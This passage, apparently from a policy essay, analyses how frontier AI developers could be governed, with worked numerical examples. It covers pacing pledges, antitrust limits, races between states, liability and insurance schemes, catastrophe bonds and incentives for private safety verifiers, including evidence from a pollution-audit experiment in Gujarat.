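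The firm promises were much narrower than the call. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither promise limits how fast a company can develop AI. Anthropic had argued four months earlier, in *2028* (2026), that America and its allies must stay ahead of China, which suggests that its willingness to slow down depends on what others do.

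*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a regulator. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace of its own, slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's abilities get ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

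Suppose two equally advanced firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research moves at 40% of their top speed. If both slow down to match safety research, their profits grow by 4% a year, 6 percentage points less. If they face a constant risk of disaster whenever they are ahead of safety research, both are better off if both slow down once that risk exceeds 6% a year.

Each firm might still prefer to race while the other paces. In the model, racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, and pacing is the only one when risk is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Public pledges could do the most good in this middle range, because they can change expectations even if nobody can enforce them. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

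Secrecy undermines an agreement to slow down. If one firm keeps to 40% of top speed while the other secretly races for six months, the cheat gains a lead worth nearly four months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. If the secret lasts two months, the lead is worth just over one. Evaluators inside a company could expose cheating sooner if they can tell rivals, or at least a regulator, what they see.

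A company considering a pledge will also ask how much it would lose if others broke theirs. In the example with a prize of 100, a careful developer loses 20 if its rival cuts corners throughout, but about 2 if it finds out a tenth of the way through and responds. Askell and colleagues list low exposure to such losses as one of five factors that make cooperation more likely, along with trust, large shared gains, large shared losses and little to gain from cheating.

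Developers could make a pledge even more credible by each leaving a deposit with a third party, which they would forfeit if they broke the pledge. With a gain of 25 from cheating and a 50% chance of detection, the deposit would have to be 50. A developer could also make its pledge legally binding by writing it into its California safety framework, though the fines for breaking it are small.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, the risk that each developer imposes on others, and the contest itself. Developers that slow down together can end the contest and protect each other's profits. But even a perfect agreement between them gives them no reason to count the harm to the public, so the speed they agree on may still be too fast.

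### Antitrust law

Rival developers that agree to slow down may break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors that does nothing but limit output, without considering whether it had benefits. Injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, ruling that the law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. The EU also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that bring technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

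Some joint steps are legally much safer than others. Agreeing on a common test, or on the access that evaluators should get, is close to ordinary standard-setting, which American courts judge case by case. An agreement to release nothing before June would be far riskier. Developers may lobby together for a legal limit on their pace, and if Congress passed one, they could obey it without an agreement among themselves.

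Each developer may also slow down on its own and watch what the others do, which is all that the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* need. But a public offer to slow down if a named rival does the same could look like an invitation to collude, so lawyers will probably advise companies to make their offers to the government instead.

Agreements among the leading companies warrant legal suspicion. Critics of the pacing proposals, including Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect those companies and their profits. An agreement among the companies could do the same, and it might not reduce the risk if a newcomer outside it raced ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms and no newcomers, so it can't settle whether an agreement would have these effects.

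### Races between states

A government can force its own developers to slow down, but doing so may let another country win the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* notes that countries trying to outcompete their rivals may therefore regulate too little.

Put the two developers from the fine example in different countries, and let each one that cuts corners add 20 to the average harm in both countries. Country A's results are:

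| | B's developer is careful | B's developer cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A's developer is careful | 50 | 10 |
| A's developer cuts corners | 55 | 15 |

Whatever Country B does, Country A does better by letting its developer cut corners, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 15 when they could have had 50. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a similar game between the United States and China. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage when the game is played only once.

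If each corner-cutter added 30 to the harm in each country instead of 20, both governments would require care out of self-interest alone, because the extra 25 gained from cutting corners would be less than the added harm at home. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that a greater risk of catastrophe doesn't deter the race. The disagreement is partly about whether one country's restraint makes the world any safer. In the example, suppose the full harm happens as soon as either developer cuts corners. Once B has cut corners, A suffers the harm either way and gains 25 by joining in, however terrible the harm is. A will hold back only if it trusts B to do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches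 a more hopeful conclusion because a firm left alone in the lead still wants to avoid disaster and may stop by itself. That firm has much less reason to stop if the winner takes nearly everything.

The size of the prize therefore matters between states too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance does more to raise the chance of winning. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that America and China are not in a race, and that a race would not be worth running. If they are right, a country gives up much less by regulating its developers than its politicians fear.

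Inspections could supply some of the missing trust, but they may work less well near the end of a race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, when countries inspect each other's research, the race slows while the technology is in development but becomes less stable in its last stage. A country that learns its rival is almost finished has little time to negotiate and a strong reason to hurry.

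## Can liability and insurance replace direct duties?

Most of the rules so far specify what developers must do before anything goes wrong. A legislature could instead let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm their models cause. A developer that expects to pay for all of the harm has as much reason to prevent it as society does, and no official has to decide which tests the developer should run.

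### Strict liability and negligence

Courts use two main liability rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the usual rule and that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

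Suppose each release of a model has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, and safeguards that cost 3 reduce the chance to 4%. Under strict liability, a developer expects to lose 10 without the safeguards and 3 + 4 = 7 with them, so it adds them. Under negligence, it also adds them if courts treat them as the proper level of care, because it then pays 3 and owes no damages.

But the two rules differ in how many models they lead it to release. If a release is worth 5, all of it profit, a strictly liable developer won't release the model, since safeguards and expected damages come to 7. Under negligence, the same developer pays only for the safeguards, so it gains 2 from the release even though society is worse off by 2 overall. Shavell points out that negligence has the same flaw for anything courts leave out of their standard of care, including research and development. A developer could neglect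 safety research for years and owe no damages, provided it used the safeguards that courts expect.

Negligence also requires the court to know what the developer did and what it should have done. If courts get this wrong, developers may take too many precautions to avoid being wrongly found liable. Under strict liability, the court only has to establish the harm and who caused it.

### Should frontier developers be strictly liable?

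The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have to pay if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over a year.

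Under the bill, victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model had a defect, and the developer couldn't argue that the model acted on its own. Victims could collect the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, and the developers would settle their shares among themselves. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable harm from other people's versions. The bill would also cancel contracts that make customers reimburse a developer for its damages.

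The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. It also compares frontier AI to blasting, because reasonable care can't remove the danger and a few companies collect the profits.

One objection to strict liability is that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model earns its developer 4, is worth another 6 to its users and does average harm of 5. Society gains 5, but a strictly liable developer loses 1 and withdraws the model. In comparing negligence with its alternatives for foundation models, Ramakrishnan discusses these outside benefits in connection with liability for misuse. The developer may recover some of the money, since Tsoy finds that a liable developer can pass the cost to downstream firms through higher access fees.

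Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, makes a different objection to strict liability for companies that sell AI. Many customers already have health insurance that covers their injuries. If the seller's insurer has to cover the same injuries, these customers pay twice, through their own premiums and through the price of the product. If strict liability reduces the average harm per customer by 1 but adds 2 to the cost of insurance, the customers it is meant to protect are worse off by 1.

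Insurance that people buy for themselves does little to prevent harm. Logue notes in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that health insurers don't adjust premiums for the AI products a person uses, so customers have no financial reason to choose safer ones. He supports making the company pay for harm when it can avoid that harm most cheaply, customers can't be deterred, and the remaining risk is insurable.

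Neither argument fits the model bill very well. Double cover matters most for routine injuries, but the bill applies only to catastrophes, which may be too large to insure. And in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), Geistfeld does support a version of strict liability, in which a company pays if its product is more dangerous than consumers would expect.

### When does liability work better than regulation?

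Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two on four grounds:

- Liability has the advantage if developers know more than officials about the risks, because each developer can choose precautions to suit its own model.
- Regulation has the advantage if developers couldn't pay for the harm they might do.
- It also has the advantage if victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they can't tell who harmed them.
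- Liability may be cheaper to run, since nobody goes to court until harm occurs, while inspectors have to work all the time. But each case is expensive. Estimates suggest that it takes a dollar or more in legal and other costs to deliver one dollar to a victim.

For AI, the first point favours liability, and the second and third often favour regulation. Someone who loses money to a fraud may never find out that a model wrote the message, let alone which one. But some victims are well placed to sue. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July attack before OpenAI did.

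Courts can raise damages to make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit, just as a regulator can raise fines when it rarely catches violations. Neither increase adds deterrence once the amount exceeds what the developer can pay.

A legislature can also combine liability with regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a regulator that sets one standard for everyone because it can't tell which firms could do the most harm. On its own, that standard makes the safer firms do too much and the more dangerous ones too little. If firms are also liable, the regulator can usually set a lower standard and rely on liability to make the dangerous firms do more.

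Suppose one developer's model could do harm of 100 and another's could do harm of 1,000. Each has a 10% chance of an accident. A standard test costs 4 and cuts the chance to 5%, and extra monitoring costs another 5 and cuts it to 4%. Victims succeed in suing 70% of the time. The table gives the cost of precautions plus the average harm:

| Rule | Developer with harm of 100 | Developer with harm of 1,000 | Total |
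|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 10 (does nothing) | 49 (does both) | 59 |
| Regulator requires both precautions | 13 | 49 | 62 |
| Regulator requires the test, plus liability | 9 | 49 | 58 |

With both tools, the regulator requires only the test. The developer with the more dangerous model adds the monitoring because it expects to save 7 in damages. The regulator gets the best possible result without finding out which developer has the more dangerous model.

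The advantage disappears if neither developer can pay more than 100. Testing would then save each of them only 3.5 in expected damages, less than its cost of 4, so liability alone would lead them to do nothing. The regulator would have to require both precautions from everyone.

### Developers that can't pay

In Shavell's model a firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make the following as small as possible:

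*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance of a lawsuit if one happens, *h* is the harm and *y* is the most the firm can pay. Once *h* exceeds *y*, the firm's calculation no longer depends on *h*.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion in harm. It could halve that risk for $2 billion. Society would save half of 1% of $1,000 billion, or $5 billion on average, which is more than the work costs. But the developer can lose only $100 billion, so it would save just $0.5 billion on average. It therefore does nothing, even if victims are certain to sue and win.

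Higher damages can't change this, because the developer already stands to lose everything, and strict liability can't either. The work would be worthwhile only for a developer with at least $400 billion in assets, and requiring developers to hold that much would exclude most companies.

The developer also has no financial reason to make a disaster less severe. Suppose another safeguard would limit the harm to $200 billion without making an accident less likely. It would save society $8 billion on average and save the developer nothing. A liable developer may therefore concentrate on preventing small accidents, where it pays for all the harm, and neglect the disasters that matter most.

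Harm as large as in this example is possible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage.

### Charging more for ordinary accidents

If a developer can't pay for a disaster, courts could charge it more for the accidents it can pay for. Chen and Hua study this idea in the *Economic Journal*. They model AI-powered products that can cause ordinary losses to outsiders and also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. An earlier version, *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, gives self-driving vehicles as the example. The company decides how much to let the AI do on its own and how much to spend on making it safer.

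Suppose using an AI for a job saves a company 4 but causes, on average, ordinary harm of 2 and extreme harm of 3, so society loses 1 overall. A company that pays only for the ordinary harm gains 2, so it uses the AI. If courts charged two and a half times the ordinary harm, the company would have to pay 5 to save 4, so it would leave the job to a person.

The higher charge can also encourage some kinds of safety research. Take a job on which AI saves 6, so that the company uses it under either rule:

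| Research | Cost | Saves society | Saves the company at normal damages | Saves the company at 2.5 times damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Halves only the extreme risk | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplied damages get the company to do the first project but not the second, which matches Chen and Hua's main results. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research if the research reduces AI's risks in general. No liability rule is fully efficient if the research targets only the extreme risk, and regulation that limits that risk directly can do better.

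They also find that raising damages above the actual harm can be worthwhile even when it reduces research. Presumably research falls because a company that uses AI less has less to gain from making it safer, but the benefit of avoiding excessive autonomy can outweigh the lost research.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that frontier developers should pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, when they cause a smaller harm that could have been part of a much worse one. Weil would also put some of the money into an AI safety fund and require insurance for training and deploying advanced systems.

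Weil acknowledges that companies might eliminate these warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk, as in the second project above. He therefore wants damages to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues that courts would probably estimate this poorly, giving developers such a noisy signal that they might prefer to invest in lawyers.

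### Liability and early access for defenders

Some harms also depend on what potential victims do. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or a criminal exploit them. The bank has to repair all of them, because an attacker needs only one to get in. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how long the bank should have the model to itself and how much of the harm from a breach it should pay for.

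More liability makes the bank search harder for flaws, but the attacker knows that flaws will soon disappear and hurries to find one first. Suppose that, without any head start, making the bank pay for all the harm instead of half raises its spending from 3 to 6 and reduces the average harm only from 10 to 8. The total of spending and harm rises from 13 to 14, so half liability is better.

A head start changes this, because the bank can make repairs while the attacker is locked out. Suppose the bank's spending and the average harm add up to the following:

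| Head start | Bank pays half the harm | Bank pays all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 14 |
| Two months | 10 | 10.5 |
| Six months | 8 | 7 |

Everyone else has to wait for a useful model in the meantime. If each month of waiting costs society 0.5, the best choice is a six-month head start with full liability, for a total of 10. If a month costs 1, a two-month head start with half liability is best, for a total of 12. If it costs 2, the developer should release the model to everyone at once and the bank should pay half the harm. Gans also finds that the more valuable wide access is, the shorter the head start and the weaker the liability may need to be. In some cases it is best to withhold the model.

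His results hold when the bank's initial exposure is small. They concern the bank's liability rather than the developer's, so they don't settle what the developer should pay if it releases the model too early. He also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access is the best choice more often, but the head start needn't be longer.

Anthropic has already tried a head start of this kind. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms access to the model Mythos Preview to defend their own software and open-source software. Other firms and the independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws had to use considerably weaker tools. A head start therefore protects only the defenders who get it, unless they repair software that everyone uses. The study also considers the risk that publishing more flaws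 may help attackers.

### Would insurers make developers more careful?

Compulsory insurance could in theory solve the problem of the $100 billion developer. If the developer had to buy cover for the full $1,000 billion, a fair premium would be $10 billion at a 1% risk and $5 billion at a 0.5% risk. Spending $2 billion on safety work to halve the risk would therefore cut its premium by $5 billion, so the developer would do the work.

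Insurance rewards a developer's safety work only if the insurer can see the work and lowers the premium. If the premium stays the same, halving the risk saves the developer nothing, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Insurers that can't observe a customer's precautions usually cover only part of a loss, so that the customer still has a reason to prevent it.

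The record of insurers in other industries is mixed. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes safety codes that American states and cities adopt. Car insurers funded an institute whose crash-test ratings have shaped vehicle design for decades. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also describes insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

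Cristian Trout concludes that insurers do most to reduce harm when accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than customers, because market pressure is weakest in those cases. An insurer can also correct for founders who are too optimistic about their own technology, since it loses money if it shares their optimism.

Trout expects little of this to happen without a law. He recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. That insurer would have no competitors to undercut and could build expertise on a handful of companies. He would bar developers from using insurers that they own outright, because that only moves losses around within the same company. He also finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party liable regardless of fault.

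The proposal deserves some caution. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the company didn't fund the research. An insurer that the developers own together can pay out only what they and its backers have put in, so it can't fully cover the largest disasters.

### Insurers are leaving AI out

Insurers have recently started to withdraw coverage for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that American state officials had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Most existing policies are still thought to cover AI, so the exclusions will take effect as firms renew them.

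Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI because they have few past losses to learn from and can't see how their customers use it. Many customers also depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable.

Some specialist insurers do offer cover, with conditions. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring it, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of AI. But these policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly can't get more than about $300 million of cover, which is 0.03% of the harm in the example above. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

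Exclusions will mostly affect the firms that use AI, since developers' contracts often limit what they owe their customers. A large bank without cover has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, so it may take more care or drop the chatbot. A small firm may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent. CSIS credits insurers' demands with shaping how companies protect their computers, but says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' claims. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed verifiers and, later, a government backstop for the largest losses.

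### A government scheme with prices based on risk

A government can cover losses that private insurers can't. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, an earlier paper by Trout, proposes that developers of the largest models pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run in return for cover against disasters. If the fee equalled the average harm, the $100 billion developer would pay $10 billion before training its model and could save $5 billion by halving the risk. The developer would need only enough money for the fee, so the fee could make it take into account the full cost of a disaster that it could never pay for afterwards.

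The price of coverage can easily fail to reward safety, as it did in the nuclear industry. The American government calculated each nuclear plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

To find better prices, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If they predict on average that 25% of the group will call a model dangerous, and 40% do, those who called it dangerous earn a bonus. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect it to be, so each expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others are honest too.

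Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since they pay the fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and surveying mostly independent experts. But a developer would then gain by exaggerating its rivals' risks. He also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. Unless the survey estimates each developer's risk separately, this would repeat the mistake of the nuclear fees, because two developers with equally large models would pay the same however careful they were.

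Even with perfect prices, no government could pay for a disaster that destroyed it, so for the most extreme risks the fee would work purely as a tax. Trout also says the survey method needs more testing in practice.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other developers would cover the remaining damages, with riskier companies paying more. American insurers already do something similar when one of them fails, through state-run guaranty funds.

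Suppose there are five developers, each worth $100 billion, and one of them runs the 1% risk of a $1,000 billion disaster. Halving the risk still saves that developer only $0.5 billion, so its own incentive doesn't change, but it now also saves each of the other four $0.5 billion. The total saving of $2.5 billion exceeds the $2 billion cost, so all five would gain if each paid $0.4 billion towards the work. With only three developers, the total saving would be $1.5 billion and the work wouldn't happen.

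The scheme therefore depends on rivals watching each other and making deals. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on outside audits or set up joint insurance, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law. But each developer would prefer the others to pay for the work, and few would want a competitor's inspectors in their offices.

The main objection is moral hazard, since a developer may take more risks if it expects its rivals to pay. Friedman replies that this needn't happen if rivals pay only after the company at fault has exhausted its own funds, because that company would still have as much to lose as it does now. If rivals had to start paying once the company had lost $50 billion, its saving from halving the risk would fall to $0.25 billion.

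He concedes that ruining the company might sometimes be a mistake, for instance if it was close to an important safety discovery or if a less careful rival would hire its staff. The other developers could then pay earlier but treat the money as a loan, or the government could deny the company grants. He also argues that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears the losses that a developer can't pay. Moving those losses to its rivals at least gives someone with technical knowledge a reason to object.

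Friedman suggests measuring risk with a formula that includes computing power, the number of parameters and revenue from AI. Like the nuclear fees, this formula rewards developers more for being small than for being careful. A careful company could also go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake, which gives it a reason to leave the country or oppose the law.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise money from investors to cover disasters. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, based on those that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them interest every year. If a disaster meets the conditions in the contract, some or all of the money goes towards the damages, and the investors lose it.

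The interest has to be high because nobody knows the risk. AI Frontiers assumes investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want interest equal to that 2% plus four to six times as much again, or 10% to 14% in total. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350–500 million of cover. The proposal suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

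An independent index would rate each developer's safety work, and developers with better ratings would pay less interest. The savings would be modest at the starting size. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if its rate fell from 14% to 10%.

The contract also has to define what counts as a disaster. The bonds could pay out after a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit, is faster but may not reflect the actual harm. The bonds could instead pay out when losses across the industry pass a threshold, but then each developer would have less reason to prevent its own accidents.

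A serious AI disaster would probably also lower the price of AI shares, so investors could lose money on the bonds and the shares at once. Some could protect themselves by betting against the shares. AI Frontiers suggests that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. Poor sales could equally mean that investors don't trust the safety ratings or can't tell when they would lose their money.

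## Can the checking be given to private verifiers?

Insurers lose money when something goes wrong, so they have a reason to check developers. Most proposals for private checking rely instead on verifiers, who could make up for public testers' lack of money and skills. But verifiers have their own interests, and they usually get their income from the developers they check.

### Regulatory markets and opt-in certification

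The best-known proposal is the regulatory market, which Hadfield and Clark first published in 2019 and revised in 2026. It works like this:

1. The government decides what result it wants. The result can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI may approve a fraudulent payment, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring tools that unjustifiably disadvantage a protected group.
2. The government licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve the result, and keeps auditing them afterwards.
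3. Companies that build or use AI must buy oversight from one of these licensed bodies.

The private regulators write the detailed rules, monitor their clients and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to push them to invent better tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. One body could also work in many countries if each government licensed it. (Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy this oversight.)

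A Chinese standard shows what a numerical target might look like. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. In a regulatory market, the government would set those two figures and the verifiers would compete to find the best way to test whether models meet them.

Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could have a government-authorised private body certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, victims couldn't sue them in tort (the law of compensation for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. The body would oversee the whole company, since models change too often to certify one at a time. It could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged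 it directly.

Suppose certification costs a developer 3. A developer that expects to pay 5 in damages for misuse will join, and one that expects to pay 1 won't. So the scheme attracts few developers if courts rarely hold them responsible for what users do.

The protection also changes what developers do after they join. If another safeguard costs 1 and would cut average damages from 5 to 2, a liable developer adds it. A certified developer saves nothing by adding it, so it adds the safeguard only if the verifier requires it. The verifier's mistakes therefore matter more in Ball's scheme than in one that leaves liability in place.

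Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, campaigns for private verification and has proposed a milder reward. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, courts would presume that a verified company had met a heightened standard of care, but a victim could still prove otherwise.

### Why the developer shouldn't choose its own verifier

A verifier that depends on a developer for business has a reason to pass it. Suppose a verifier expects future profits of 40, including 10 from one developer. If it fails that developer, it loses the 10. If it wrongly passes the developer and someone finds out, it loses its licence and the whole 40. Honesty is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 25%.

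With only two equally large clients, each would be worth 20, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50%. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because a handful of developers would supply most of the verifiers' work. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2007–8 financial crisis, because the issuers of securities paid for their ratings.

Regulatory markets are supposed to use licensing to keep private verifiers from going easy on the developers who hire them. But competition could push verifiers either to test more cleverly or to be more lenient, and a developer with something to hide prefers a lenient verifier. The regulator has to be able to distinguish cleverer testing from leniency.

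### What should verifiers be paid for?

If the government pays verifiers, it has to decide what to pay them for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this choice with two developers racing for a prize. A verifier can invest in good tools, which cost it 1 more than it can recover from its clients. With them it catches 60% of the developers that cut corners, and without them it catches none. The government can't see which verifiers have invested, but developers can see this before they decide how careful to be.

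In the main example, the prize is worth 100, and a developer that cuts corners works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of disaster if it wins. A developer with a careful rival and a poor verifier earns 60 by cutting corners and 49 by being careful. Under a good verifier, a developer caught cutting corners has to slow down to half the careful speed. Cutting corners then earns only about 44, so the developer prefers to be careful. With these numbers, verifiers deter corner-cutting once they catch about 43% of it.

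Suppose the government offers verifiers 1.2. The table shows what they earn when developers are careful only under a good verifier:

| What the government pays for | Good verifier earns | Poor verifier earns |
|---|---|---|
| Every check, whatever happens | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Catching an unsafe developer | −1 | 0 |
| Every check, but the verifier repays the money if it misses an unsafe developer | 0.2 | 0 |

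An unconditional payment rewards poor verifiers more than good ones. Paying verifiers only for the violations they find fails because developers behave when they face a good verifier, who then has nothing to find. Raising the bounty doesn't help, and it may tempt verifiers to invent violations. A reputation system that ranks verifiers by how many violations they find has the same faults.

The repayment rule works because it pays verifiers for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for finding it. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good tools, which is 1 here. If a poor verifier would catch each of the two unsafe developers half the time by luck, it would catch both, and so keep its payment, a quarter of the time. The payment would then have to exceed 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33.

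### Where the repayment rule fails

The rule relies on the government discovering what verifiers miss, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only one miss in five, a poor verifier would keep four-fifths of its payment on average, and the payment would have to exceed 5 instead of 1. To find most of the misses, the government would also need some of the skills it was hoping to hire.

Good verifiers also lose money if developers cut corners regardless. They keep the payment only when they catch both developers, which happens 36% of the time, so they lose about 0.57 on average and stop investing. Keeping them in business would take a payment of about 2.8. Bova and colleagues mostly see the verifiers' withdrawal as an advantage, since it tends to happen when the risk is low and society would prefer developers to go faster. A public regulator with the same detection rate would deter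 all the corner-cutting that society wants to prevent, but it would also keep punishing developers when it shouldn't.

As with Han and colleagues' voluntary pledges, that advantage shrinks when disasters also hurt outsiders. When Bova and colleagues include large harms of this kind, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. Their case for private verifiers over a public regulator is therefore weakest for catastrophic risks, provided the regulator can detect as much as the verifiers can, which it might not be able to do at present.

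Even under the repayment rule, some verifiers in their simulations grow complacent once developers are behaving well, and corner-cutting returns. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), assumes 50 developers and 50 verifiers. Cutting the number of verifiers to ten makes no difference, but cutting the number of developers to ten weakens the benefits, and frontier AI has fewer than ten developers.

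### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting factories there had to submit yearly environmental audits by private auditors whom they chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years, and published the results in 2013.

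They randomly chose about half the plants for the new rules and left the others under the old ones. For the plants under the new rules:

- The regulator assigned auditors at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

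In a separate experiment, the same economists had the regulator double its inspections of some plants. Compliance improved only slightly, partly because the extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator targeted itself. So the quality and targeting of checks can matter more than their number.

### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest applies to AI verifiers, and so does the simplest remedy. A regulator can assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers without knowing how to measure a model's safety. Repeat checks would also provide a way to find problems that verifiers missed before a disaster reveals them, which is necessary for the repayment rule.

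However, the experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much assignment and central payment would achieve without repeat checks. Repeat checks are harder in AI. A technician can measure the same chimney again with a standard instrument and compare the result with the legal limit on smoke, but two competent teams can test the same model and disagree because they asked different questions or spent different amounts of time on it. A second team can fairly repeat a named test only if the developer keeps the exact version of the model and gives that team the same access.

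Random assignment is also harder to game when there are hundreds of factories and many auditors, because a factory can't easily work out which auditor to befriend. But perhaps only three or four verifiers will be able to examine a frontier model, so each will soon be assigned to the same developers again. Random assignment also removes the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on. Verifiers could compete on accuracy instead if the regulator gave more work to those whose results held up in repeat checks.

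### The schemes adopted in 2026

California's governor signed two laws on private verifiers on 9 September 2026, and Connecticut had already created a pilot in the spring:

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire a verifier? | No | No | No |
| What the state does | Designates verifiers with proven expertise | Registers everyone who sells AI audits under state law | May approve up to five verifiers |
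| When | State must set criteria by 2028 | Registration compulsory from 2029 | Runs for several years |
| Effect in court | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | None specified | Certification helps a company but doesn't fully protect it |

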